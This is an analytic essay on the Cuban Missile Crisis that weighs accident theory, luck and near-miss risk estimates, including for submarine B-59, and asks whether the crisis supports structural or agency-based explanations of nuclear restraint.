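In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, Waltz's opponent in the debate over the spread of nuclear weapons, tested both theories on the American alert of October 1962. He also applied them to later events, such as the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland.

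Sagan chose nuclear weapons because they are a hard case for normal accident theory. The American armed services had strong reasons to avoid an accident, plenty of money, and disciplined people who lived largely apart from civilian life. If dangerous failures kept happening even under these conditions, high reliability theorists would struggle to explain them.

Both theories are consistent with the absence of an accidental war during the crisis. High reliability theorists can credit the safeguards, and normal accident theorists can say that a rare accident need not happen in any particular fortnight. Sagan therefore looked at the incidents that occurred during the crisis. He found many, and concluded that common sense, Soviet restraint and luck had often mattered more than the safeguards. Perrow, who was not a neutral judge because he had originated normal accident theory, wrote that Sagan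 had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity", in a review quoted by Princeton University Press.

Some evidence suggests that the alert was less dangerous. American B-52s flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert around the time of the crisis without a reported accident. The official on the Wisconsin runway may have been a lucky improviser, but he may also have been the last of several safeguards. Much of the dispute depends on such judgements about individual incidents.

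### The Atlas launch and the two U-2s

Early in the crisis, American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put nuclear warheads on nine Atlas intercontinental missiles. At four in the morning on 26 October, the base launched another Atlas over the Pacific on a test flight that the Air Force had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody in Washington had given a further order, and senior leaders did not know about the launch.

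If Soviet observers knew that Vandenberg was arming its missiles, they might have mistaken a test launch from the base for an attack. Michael Krepon points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit to detect the launch. This gap in Soviet technology, rather than any American safeguard, may have prevented a misunderstanding.

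Krepon could not say why the test launch went ahead. The base commander may not have seen the connection with Cuba, or he may have wanted to send Moscow a message. A simpler explanation, based on Allison's organizational-process model, is that the launch was scheduled and nobody was responsible for cancelling it. The launch is documented, but the claim that it nearly caused a war is speculation, because there is no evidence that anyone in Moscow noticed it.

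On 27 October Captain Chuck Maultsby flew a U-2 towards the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. Nobody had thought to cancel these flights during the crisis. His compass was unreliable so close to the pole, the northern lights dazzled him, and he strayed deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to bring him home.

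Because of the alert, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which the Air Force intended for Soviet bombers. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman quotes Sagan's remark that the only control left was "the discipline of the individual pilots".

Maultsby left Soviet airspace before the Soviet and American fighters met. Hellman writes that the Soviet fighters never reached him, while others say the Soviet pilots held their fire at the last moment. If Hellman is right, Soviet restraint did not prevent a shootdown, because the pilots never had the chance to shoot. Historians agree that the flight took place and that the F-102s carried nuclear missiles. Nobody knows whether an American pilot would have fired one, or how Soviet leaders would have interpreted a nuclear explosion near their Arctic border.

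About an hour after Maultsby crossed the Soviet border, a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down another U-2, flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order on their own authority. The Joint Chiefs understandably but wrongly assumed that Moscow had escalated on purpose.

Kennedy kept the incident from escalating by dropping his plan to attack the battery. Hellman suggests that he held back because killing Soviet soldiers would have put Khrushchev under the same pressure to retaliate that Kennedy faced. The evidence is better than for the other incidents because it includes both the ExComm tapes and Malinovsky's telegram of reproach to Pliev. Within a few hours, officers escalated without permission, as Sagan would expect, and a frightened leader chose not to follow them, as Jervis would expect.

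### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy hunted them without knowing about the torpedoes. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed signalling to submarines with practice depth charges, which made a loud bang but did little damage. A lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale* recalled in 2002 that his crew resented being limited to these charges and added hand grenades, packed in toilet-roll tubes to delay the explosion until the grenades were near the hull.

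On the night of 27 October one of the submarines, B-59, had to surface among American ships because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, and his crew had been working in extreme heat and bad air. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also on board. In a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, he described aircraft 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinding searchlights and more than 300 rounds of gunfire.

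The witnesses disagree about what Savitsky did. Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio-intercept unit, said that under the depth charges Savitsky thought war might have started and ordered the crew to arm the nuclear torpedo, before others talked him into surfacing. According to Peace News's summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's account, two other officers, Viktor Mikhailov and Anatoly Leonenko, also said he gave the order before the submarine surfaced.

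Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, gave a different account in 2012, in which Savitsky panicked on the surface. He took the American gunfire for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. While Savitsky waited to get below, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

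None of these four men saw the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was not on board. Arkhipov did see it, but in his talk he did not say that Savitsky had tried to use the nuclear torpedo, and he claimed no credit. He said that Savitsky *could* have dived by instinct and then behaved as if he were at war. He also said that Savitsky was too shocked to give any orders, which is hard to reconcile with Ketov's version.

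Arkhipov had reason to say little, because he believed journalists were using the story to discredit the Soviet armed forces. Savitsky had already died. The report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 mentions no such incident, and the main Russian records of the voyage were still secret in 2022.

In many retellings, including Krepon's, three officers vote on whether to fire and Arkhipov vetoes it. Ketov described nothing like a vote, but Svetlana Savranskaya, who interviewed him for the National Security Archive, says that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky.

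Sergey Radchenko, who co-wrote *MAD, not Marx*, is sceptical of the whole story. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, he calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and endorses another historian's view that the chance of a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". His criticism of the evidence is more convincing than his view of the odds, because poor evidence is as weak a basis for calling a risk tiny as for calling it large. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, since several of his colleagues say he did, but the claim that Arkhipov alone prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond what they saw.

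### Battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba

The smaller nuclear weapons in Cuba would have mattered most if the Americans had invaded. On 28 October the Joint Chiefs were still recommending an air attack followed by an invasion. Before Kennedy announced the blockade, his staff had prepared an alternative speech announcing that the Air Force had just bombed the missile sites.

An invasion force would have faced about ten times the 4,000 Soviet personnel that the CIA thought were in Cuba. According to *Nuclear Folly*, The American Scholar's review of Plokhy's book of the same name, McNamara learned only in 1992 that Soviet nuclear warheads had already been on the island when the Americans discovered the missiles. He then concluded that Soviet troops would "almost surely" have used nuclear weapons against an invasion and that the United States would have had to respond with its own.

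McNamara was probably too certain, since Malinovsky never signed the September order that would have given Pliev more freedom, and Moscow banned nuclear use on 22 October. Radchenko concludes that Pliev probably never had authority to fire on his own, but warns that the remaining uncertainty matters a lot. The Soviet armed forces had never sent nuclear weapons so far from home and had no established procedures for doing so.

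A ban also works only if officers obey it. Soviet officers had just shot down an American aircraft without permission, and an invasion would have put them under far more pressure. The danger was real, but it depended on an invasion that Kennedy never ordered, so this case is weaker evidence about the role of luck than the Atlas launch.

### How small risks add up

Most of these incidents were unlikely to cause a war, but an invented example shows why a series of them can still be alarming. Suppose a crisis produces ten incidents, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, and the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The chance of war is then

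1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

No one would call any of these incidents a close call on its own. Nine times out of ten the crisis would end peacefully, and the people who lived through it might well conclude that their safeguards had worked.

Kennedy's speechwriter, Sorensen, reported that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. For ten incidents to produce that risk, each would need a 4 to 7 per cent chance of starting a war. Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which would mean about 0.1 per cent per incident. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary and a member of ExComm, said that he and his colleagues saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while McNamara remembered thinking that he might not live out the week.

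Sorensen quoted Kennedy on the odds of war, which could include a conventional war or one that one side started on purpose, while Bundy and Dillon meant nuclear war. Even so, four people with access to much the same information gave very different estimates.

Real incidents are not independent, which could make the total risk higher or lower. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the other side is extremely nervous. If it is, each incident has a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, and if it isn't, none can cause one. Each incident still carries a 1 per cent risk on average, but the total falls from 9.6 to about 6.5 per cent. But one incident can also make the next more dangerous. If Soviet fighters had killed Maultsby on the day that a Soviet missile killed Anderson, Kennedy would have found it harder to believe that either death was an accident.

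### Hellman's use of near misses

Engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by studying how often the early steps toward it have occurred. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. In that crash, debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had pierced a fuel tank, so an engineer could have seen the danger before the crash.

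Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear war. He thinks that, if the reports about B-59 are correct, it is reasonable to put the chance that the captain would have used the torpedo at around 25 per cent, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. He also believes the worst month of the missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk of nuclear war since 1955.

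He estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent in an average year. At that rate, a child who lives to 85 would more likely than not see one.

Hellman puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent because he thinks 10 per cent is too high and 0.1 per cent too low. At 10 per cent, the world would have had only about one chance in a thousand of getting through the 66 years he counts without a nuclear war. He considers 0.1 per cent too low because it would mean that current policies could probably continue for about a thousand years without one. One crisis as serious as Cuba in 66 years suggests 15 in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war.

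The argument against a yearly risk of 10 per cent is strong, but the argument against 0.1 per cent depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If Bundy was right and each such crisis carries a risk of one in 100, there is only a 14 per cent chance that any of the 15 crises would end in nuclear war. If the risk is one in three, nuclear war is almost certain. Sixty-six years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the yearly risk is as low as 0.1 per cent. The chance of such a run would be about 94 per cent at that risk, but still about 52 per cent if the yearly risk were 1 per cent.

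Hellman's figure for B-59 has a similar weakness. Using the torpedo would not necessarily have led to general war. If there was a 25 per cent chance that Savitsky would fire and a one-in-three chance that this would lead to general war, the incident carried a risk of about 8 per cent. If the chances were 5 and 10 per cent, the risk was 0.5 per cent. Historians have no good way to choose between these figures.

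The known near misses may also be unrepresentative. The political scientist Andrew Bennett, writing in the same volume as Hellman, notes that government secrecy leaves any list of close calls biased and incomplete. He thinks a better list could help establish a minimum for the risk, since there were presumably more incidents than the public knows about. That is reasonable about the number of incidents, but a longer list would not show how close each one came to war.

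### Whether the leaders feared the right things

Loss of control could have started a war in October 1962, but fear of losing control also helped to end the crisis. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, wrote that both sides drew back because they sensed that events were getting out of control. This is a difficulty for defenders of the nuclear revolution thesis, because Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" requires a real chance of disaster. Leaders cannot be restrained by that threat without running some of the risk.

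Some American officials later treated the fear of accidental war as useful. Hellman quotes a 1995 US Strategic Command report recommending that some elements of American forces appear "potentially 'out of control'" to frighten adversaries. Adversaries are easiest to convince if the forces really could get out of control.

Kennedy and Khrushchev did not know about several of the dangers at the time, so those dangers cannot have frightened them into settling.

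| Danger | Did Kennedy know at the time? | Did Khrushchev know at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas test launch | No | Probably not |
| U-2 over Siberia | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear missiles on the F-102s | Probably not | Probably not |
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Yes | Yes |
| B-59 and its nuclear torpedo | No | Probably knew of the torpedo but not the incident |
| Battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba | Not about most of them | Yes |

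The incidents that the two leaders knew about seem to have had an effect. In his letter of 28 October accepting Kennedy's terms, Khrushchev complained about the U-2 over Siberia, which Soviet forces could easily have taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy had to deal with that flight and the loss of another U-2 over Cuba on the day he decided to offer to remove the missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy expected human error, so he could fear an accidental war without knowing about every incident. He did not need to know what the F-102s were carrying to worry that a pilot might do something foolish. But this means that his fear matched the real risk only loosely. He put the chance of war as high as one in two, though he did not know about B-59's torpedo or most of the battlefield weapons in Cuba. Either he exaggerated the dangers he knew about, or the total risk was even higher than he thought.

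Too little fear would have been worse. Suppose a leader will accept a 1 per cent risk of war and believes the risk is 0.5 per cent, when it is really 5 per cent. He will keep pressing until he learns that something has gone wrong. Dillon's confidence suggests that some of Kennedy's advisers underestimated the risk in roughly this way.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott also stress how leaders perceive danger. They include failures of self-control, along with accidents, among the sources of risk. A leader may therefore have to worry about his own temper as well as his forces. Kennedy first reacted to the missiles with anger, and he was lucky to have almost a week to think before the public knew about them.

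Precautions did not always help. The Navy used practice depth charges to make submarines surface without sinking them. If Orlov is right, these charges helped convince the captain of B-59 that a war had begun.

### Luck or good judgement

Sagan and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas both think luck helped to prevent a nuclear war. In this debate, luck usually means a good outcome that nobody's plans or safeguards can explain. For example, it was lucky that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite when the United States launched the Atlas, because nobody had arranged this to keep the Americans safe.

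According to Kalanyos (2025) in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Sagan did not want to overstate the role of luck because many other factors also shaped the crisis. Pelopidas gives luck more weight. He and Kjølv Egeland criticize Schelling for dismissing dangers that nobody can predict or control, and Kalanyos likewise objects to scholars who turn luck into a probability. That objection is a fair warning about estimates like Hellman's, but if nobody can say anything about the odds, it is hard to see how anyone could call one crisis more dangerous than another.

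In *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, Patricia Lewis, Pelopidas and Heather Williams argued that individual judgement, often in breach of the rules, had prevented the use of nuclear weapons on several occasions. Tertrais, by contrast, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017) and argued that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful and that the supposed close calls were not very close.

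Norris notes a "general agreement" that October 1962 was the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Tertrais could accept that, since even the most dangerous of several incidents may not have come near to causing one.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count a sensible person in the right place as luck. Arkhipov was chief of staff for the whole brigade and might have sailed on another of the four submarines. Tertrais is right to credit the general prudence of such people if most officers in Arkhipov's position would have calmed Savitsky down, but if few would have, the world was lucky that Arkhipov was on B-59. Researchers can't test this directly, but they could compare how officers behaved in many similar incidents.

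Judgement explains the outcomes of some October 1962 incidents much better than those of others. Kennedy considered his reasons and chose not to retaliate for Anderson's death. Nobody made a comparable choice about the Atlas launch, and Maultsby's escape depended mostly on distance and fuel.

Radchenko gives another reason to distrust dramatic accounts. Historians attract more readers with a story of near-extinction, and they can feel responsible for warning people about the danger. That is true, but the people in charge of the weapons had an incentive to play down the danger. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. McNamara, who had helped manage the crisis, argued until late in his life that luck had not played a role in it.

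The two sides also differ about what would have followed a single nuclear explosion. Sagan thought it would probably have led to a general war, because confused and frightened officers would have made further mistakes. Radchenko stresses that only the American or Soviet leaders could have ordered an all-out strike. Khrushchev's private remarks suggest he would have looked for a way to stop. But he might not have learned what had happened in time, since Moscow and Washington had no direct line and he had resorted to the radio to get his acceptance through quickly.

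### If accidents are only a matter of time

If Sagan is right, the number of crises matters as much as how well leaders handle each one. If each crisis carried a 9.6 per cent risk of war, the world would have about an even chance of getting through seven without war. Good intentions would do little to reduce the risk, because democracies and dictatorships both have to rely on organizations to manage their weapons. Long quiet periods might be dangerous too, as governments cut safety budgets and officers become careless.

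Sagan recommended controlling existing weapons better and trying to persuade other countries not to acquire them. Someone who accepts his diagnosis could still object that the two policies conflict. A government that spends billions on modernizing its arsenal, even to make it safer, shows other countries that it intends to keep it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament in return for other countries' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers' failure to disarm makes the other countries' promise harder to defend at home.

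This is a good objection to large modernization programmes, but a weaker one to cheap measures such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the crisis, which did not commit either of them to keeping any warheads. Taken further, the argument leads to a world government strong enough to stop countries from rearming. That would address the problem at its source, but it is much harder to achieve than safer procedures, and people would still need those procedures in the meantime.

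Sagan's disagreement with Waltz over the spread of nuclear weapons follows from the same theory. Waltz expects fear to restrain governments regardless of how they work internally, while Sagan expects almost any organization to have accidents eventually, even when governments get along. Sagan thinks new nuclear states would be especially at risk because they have less money for safeguards and some have weak civilian control over their armed forces. If such a state has only a few weapons and fears losing them in a surprise attack, it may also let local commanders fire them without waiting for orders.

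## Whether 1962 supports structural explanation

Fear of nuclear war helped bring about the settlement, but forces on alert also created a risk of a war nobody wanted. It is still unclear how much of this came from the situation and how much from the particular people in it.

One way to test whether 1962 supports structural explanation is to imagine replacing a single person and leaving everything else the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use this idea to separate structure from agency, and although they were writing about technology, their reasoning applies to any risk. People who focus on agency assume that changing one person's motives or competence could make harm much less likely, while those who focus on structure expect that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask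 what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

One historical example of a structural explanation concerns the European railway system before 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to cause the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

On this test, a cause is structural if replacing one person would leave the risk roughly the same. The result depends on who the replacement is. Suppose nine of ten plausible presidents would run a 5 per cent risk of war in a crisis, and the tenth would run a 50 per cent risk. Replacing one of the nine with another leaves the risk at 5 per cent, but replacing him with the tenth makes war ten times as likely. A fair test should therefore consider everyone who could realistically have held the post.

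### Replacing a president, a premier and an officer

Robert Kennedy thought the outcome depended heavily on who was president. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes his view that if any of half a dozen members of ExComm had been president, the world would very likely have been "plunged in a catastrophic war". That was roughly half of the senior advisers, who numbered only about a dozen.

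Robert Kennedy was not an impartial judge of his brother. According to Dobbs, he was also a leading advocate of invasion on the first day. Advisers are freer to be bold than the person who has to give the order, and John Kennedy himself wanted to attack at first. Someone else who favoured an air strike might also have had second thoughts as president.

If the president had gone ahead with the strike, the risk would probably have risen, though war would not have been certain. Dobbs thinks Khrushchev might have accepted the humiliation or retaliated somewhere else, such as Berlin. Soviet officers in Cuba might also have used nuclear weapons whatever Moscow told them. The president would have faced the same nuclear danger after the strike as before it, and he might have stopped there. But he would have had less time to think and less control over what happened next.

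A premier who thought as Castro did would have been even more dangerous in Khrushchev's place. He might have left his commander in Cuba free to use nuclear weapons and would have been much less likely to withdraw the missiles.

Such a man, however, probably could not have led the Soviet Union in 1962. Khrushchev's colleagues supported the retreat, and two years later they forced him to retire, partly because of his Cuban adventure. Castro also had less to lose from escalation than Khrushchev did, because he expected an invasion that would destroy his government whether or not anyone used nuclear weapons. He might have thought differently if he had been responsible for the Soviet Union.

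Junior officers could also have made a difference. According to Dobbs, Soviet troops moved nuclear cruise missiles to within fifteen miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo, and a major commanded them. On the submarine B-59, if the usual story is right, Arkhipov was at first the only one of three officers to argue against using the nuclear torpedo. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, asks whether the odds of using it were therefore one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments.

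Bennett counts twelve incidents during the crisis that could have led to unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If each carried an independent 1 per cent risk of war, the total risk would be about 11.4 per cent. Putting a perfectly reliable officer in charge of one incident would reduce the total only to about 10.5 per cent, because the risk from the other eleven would remain. A reckless officer in that position, with a 20 per cent chance of starting a war, would raise the total to about 28 per cent.

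The crisis therefore gives structural explanation mixed support. Making one officer more careful would have changed little, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy suggests, but a much less careful officer could have changed a lot. Replacing either leader would also have mattered, though probably less than it seems when we imagine the most alarming replacements.

### Why two such different leaders made concessions

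The best argument for a structural explanation is that Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved so similarly despite having little in common. Craig and Radchenko point out that, as war came closer, each was ready to offer more than the other was demanding. Khrushchev was willing to settle without the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy was prepared to make that concession in public. That makes sense if both feared war more than giving too much away.

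In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons "induce caution all around" and used the missile crisis as an example.

Two leaders are a very small sample for testing a structural explanation, and they were responding to each other, so one man's concession made the next one easier. Both had also seen the Second World War at first hand. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October described war rolling "through cities and villages", which sounds more like the German invasion of 1941 than a nuclear exchange. Mueller could say that memories of that war, rather than nuclear weapons, made them cautious.

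Evidence from leaders with different backgrounds makes the structural case somewhat stronger. Ronald Reagan approved a huge nuclear build-up in the early 1980s, yet he called people at the Pentagon who thought a nuclear war was winnable "crazy". Bennett also lists twelve episodes in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons, under a broad definition that includes putting nuclear forces on heightened alert. In about eight of them, including those in Korea and Vietnam, the opponent had no nuclear weapons. That fits the idea that fear of retaliation restrains leaders. However, nuclear-armed countries have fought non-nuclear opponents more often, so they have had more occasions to consider using nuclear weapons against them.

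### Why people facing the same threat disagreed

Kennedy's advisers faced the same missiles and read the same intelligence, but some wanted to bomb Cuba and others did not. Moscow was similarly divided. The University of Oslo's *Seminar with Joseph Torigian* summarizes new evidence from Russian archives that Khrushchev accepted the nuclear revolution but the Soviet military did not. Military exercises showed that officers underestimated how destructive nuclear weapons were. Khrushchev imposed his view by denying senior officers chances to speak their minds and promoting younger men.

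Some American officers were no more cautious. Bennett writes that General Curtis LeMay, as head of the Strategic Air Command, said he would use nuclear weapons first if he learned that Soviet forces were massing for an attack. When someone objected that this was not American policy, LeMay answered, "It's my policy. That's what I'm going to do."

Differences between these men's jobs might explain part of their disagreement, which would support structural explanation. Bennett thinks several crises, including this one, suggest that military leaders have been more willing than civilian leaders to use nuclear weapons. Training and responsibility might explain that pattern, but they do not explain why McNamara and Bundy, both senior civilians, moved in opposite directions on the same day.

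Kennedy's fear of losing control also came partly from his own experience. Dobbs traces it to his command of a patrol boat in the Second World War, which left him thinking that "the military always screws up everything", and to the failure at the Bay of Pigs. Earlier in 1962 he had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and made his aides read it too. A president without those experiences might have trusted his generals more and been less restrained by the danger of an accident, even though that danger would have been just as great.

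### One structure with two effects

The two arguments are compatible if the same structure affected leaders and their forces differently. Nuclear weapons gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to settle. Keeping those weapons ready to retaliate also gave pilots, radar operators and submarine captains more chances to start a war by mistake.

On this reading, a danger can belong to more than one category. Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at risks, so the same event can be an accident and also have structural causes. One example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They made a bad decision, but other engineers under the same pressure might have made it too.

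The accidents of October 1962 are similar. Because of the alert, any pilots sent to escort Maultsby home would have carried nuclear missiles, but whether one of them fired would have depended much more on the individual pilot.

Dobbs comes close to this view when he writes that the drama of the crisis lay in whether the two leaders could control events, not whether they wanted to. This view also helps to explain why imagining different people in the crisis gives mixed results. Most plausible leaders would have felt much the same pressure to settle, but the same arsenals made some other individuals more important, because they put many people in positions where one reckless act could have been disastrous.

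### Whether any outcome could refute it

Anyone who holds this view risks being able to explain any outcome, by crediting the leaders' restraint if a crisis ends peacefully and blaming the forces on alert if it ends in an accidental war.

Waltz made a similar complaint in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* about the claim that democracies do not fight each other. He was tempted to call it irrefutable, because once two democracies are at war, each can decide that the other was never a proper democracy.

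Waltz's own views are open to the same objection, because a small nuclear war would fit his theory almost as well as peace does. A critic in The National Interest described his nuclear world as one of "safety nets beneath safety nets". Waltz expected nuclear weapons to prevent serious fighting, but he also thought that if fighting did break out, a few carefully chosen nuclear strikes would probably end it quickly.

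To be testable, the two-effects view has to predict more than how a crisis ends.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Leaders become more cautious as they come to expect retaliation | Leaders who expect retaliation push as hard as those who do not |
| Dangerous incidents are more common when forces are on alert | Alerts bring no more incidents than quiet months |
| A war would be more likely to start by accident or without authority than on a leader's orders | Leaders who expect devastating retaliation repeatedly order attacks anyway |

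The events of 1962 fit the first prediction fairly well. McNamara became more cautious once he thought some missiles were ready to fire, and Taylor, who expected only a conventional response, did not. The second is harder to judge because, although there were many incidents that October, historians have searched that month much more thoroughly than most others. Bennett also lists false alarms in quieter times, such as in 1979, when someone mistakenly put an exercise tape into an American warning computer. Nobody has been able to test the third, because no war between the superpowers followed.

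If an alert frightens leaders into settling but also makes an accident more likely, it could raise or lower the overall risk of war. Anyone who accepts both effects therefore has to say how large each one is.

### The weapons or the conviction

Craig and Radchenko believe the nuclear revolution is a leader's "gut conviction" that he must avoid nuclear war. If so, it is not obvious whether the weapons or the conviction caused the restraint in 1962.

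Leaders facing the same nuclear danger did not always respond to it in the same way. Malenkov said publicly that nuclear war could end civilization while Khrushchev was still unwilling to say so. Mao Zedong told a Finnish diplomat in 1955 that the destruction of the Earth would hardly matter to the universe as a whole. In 1958 he began shelling islands held by Taiwan without consulting Khrushchev, who had to consider whether this would draw the Soviet Union into a war with the United States.

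Structuralists reply that nuclear weapons produce this conviction in most people who become responsible for them. Neither Mao in the 1950s nor Castro in 1962 controlled any. Several Soviet leaders who did came to similar conclusions. In January 1956 Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet head of state, said of a war with the new weapons, "We'll all die in a few generations." Khrushchev was present and did not contradict him.

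Craig and Radchenko also show how holding office could change someone's mind. In 1953 an American magazine published an article on the effects of the hydrogen bomb. Soviet officials classified the article as top secret and sent it to 23 party and government leaders. Those leaders also received reports on Soviet tests, so they learned things about nuclear war that ordinary citizens did not.

This reply is persuasive if the weapons lead almost every leader to the same conviction, because the conviction is then the means by which they cause restraint. If they convince only some leaders, restraint also depends heavily on who is in office. If each leader independently has a 95 per cent chance of becoming convinced, the chance that both leaders in a crisis are convinced is about 90 per cent. It falls to 25 per cent if each has only a 50 per cent chance.

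Nobody knows the true figure. Many of the Soviet generals worked with nuclear weapons and still underestimated them, which is a reason not to set the figure too high. But they did not bear final responsibility for a war, so their views do not directly show how a premier would think.

Mao's later record is a better test, because China acquired nuclear weapons in 1964. Waltz counted China's behaviour abroad during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, as an example of nuclear caution. Yet Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, and Bennett notes that a Soviet official then sounded out the Americans about an attack on China's nuclear sites. The crisis was dangerous, although it did not lead to a major war.

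### How little a peaceful ending proves

An invented example shows why the peaceful end of the crisis is weak evidence for structural restraint. Suppose that the chance of peace is 95 per cent if the structure restrains leaders strongly and 60 per cent if it does not. Before learning how the crisis ended, someone thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Once he learns that it ended peacefully, the chance that restraint was strong is

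(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent

His estimate rose only from 50 to 61 per cent because peace was the more likely result either way. A war would have changed it much more, lowering it to about 11 per cent.

Evidence about how leaders reached their decisions can be more informative. Suppose he finds a record of a leader privately telling colleagues, before offering terms, that he is giving way because the other side would retaliate. He puts the chance of finding such a record at 60 per cent if structural restraint was strong and 15 per cent if it was not. The record is four times as likely if restraint was strong, so together with the peaceful ending it raises his estimate to about 86 per cent. Without the record, he would need about three more independent peaceful crises to become as confident.

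Khrushchev's remark to the Presidium on 25 October is evidence of this kind, though it carries less weight than the record in the example because he had colleagues to reassure. If such a remark is only twice as likely under strong restraint as without it, the estimate rises to about 76 per cent, which is still a much larger change than peace alone would justify.

Researchers call this method process tracing because they follow the steps that led to an outcome. It can also show that a peaceful ending had a different cause from the one a theory proposes. Britain and France, both democracies, came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in Sudan. Their peaceful settlement fits the idea that democracies do not fight each other, but Waltz, drawing on the political scientist Christopher Layne, attributes it to their fear of Germany. Similarly, the absence of war in 1962 fits the nuclear revolution thesis,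 but it would fit just as well if Khrushchev had worried only about losing Cuba.

### Studying only the crises that people survived

A general nuclear war in 1962 might have killed most of the people who later wrote about the crisis and destroyed the archives they used. Historians were therefore least likely to be able to investigate the outcome from which they would have learned the most about structural restraint.

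Imagine 1,000 worlds in which structural restraint is strong and 1,000 in which it is weak. With the same odds as before, 950 of the first group and 600 of the second get through October 1962 without war. Suppose, for simplicity, that no historians survive a war. About 61 per cent of the surviving worlds have strong restraint, which matches the earlier calculation. But the historians in all 1,550 worlds know of one crisis and no war. Some people would argue that a historian who could only have observed peace learns nothing from observing it, and should still put the probability of strong restraint at 50 per cent. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, but on either view a peaceful ending is at most weak evidence of strong restraint.

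Evidence about process is less vulnerable to this problem, because the archives can differ between possible worlds in which the crisis ended peacefully, but it is still affected. Suppose half of all leaders are cautious and get through a crisis peacefully 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are bold and do so 40 per cent of the time. About 69 per cent of the peaceful crises will have had cautious leaders, so historians who look only at those crises will overestimate how common caution is.

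Secrecy makes the record more uneven. Bennett notes that most known close calls involve the United States, partly because it has released more documents than any other nuclear power. Much less is known about close calls involving China, India, Pakistan or Israel, so even a careful comparison of surviving crises relies heavily on the United States and the Soviet Union.

Living through a crisis can also make people overconfident. Clark Clifford, who later became defense secretary, thought success over Cuba had persuaded Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers that "controlled escalation" would work in Vietnam. According to Dobbs, Kennedy was more sceptical. He replied "That will last about a week" when an aide told him soon after the crisis that he was now "ten feet tall".

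### Structural pressure and structural determinism

Much of the argument about structure depends on how strong the structural claim is. The weaker claim is that a situation puts pressure on leaders by making some choices more or less attractive to nearly everyone in the role. Determinism is the much stronger claim that the situation fixes what they will do.

Waltz wrote that "structures shape and shove" but "do not determine the actions of states." He thought his theory could describe the pressures on governments, but that explaining how each government responds required a different kind of theory. *Is Neorealism a Deterministic Theory of International Relations?* argues that textbooks and critics have often called his theory deterministic and then attacked a straw man.

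Waltz also used "structure" more narrowly than most people in this debate, to mean mainly the absence of a world government and the number of great powers. He classed nuclear weapons as a change within states, although he considered them perhaps the greatest such change in history. Someone using his definition could accept the nuclear revolution thesis but deny that it is a structural theory, though it clearly is one if structure includes weapons and incentives.

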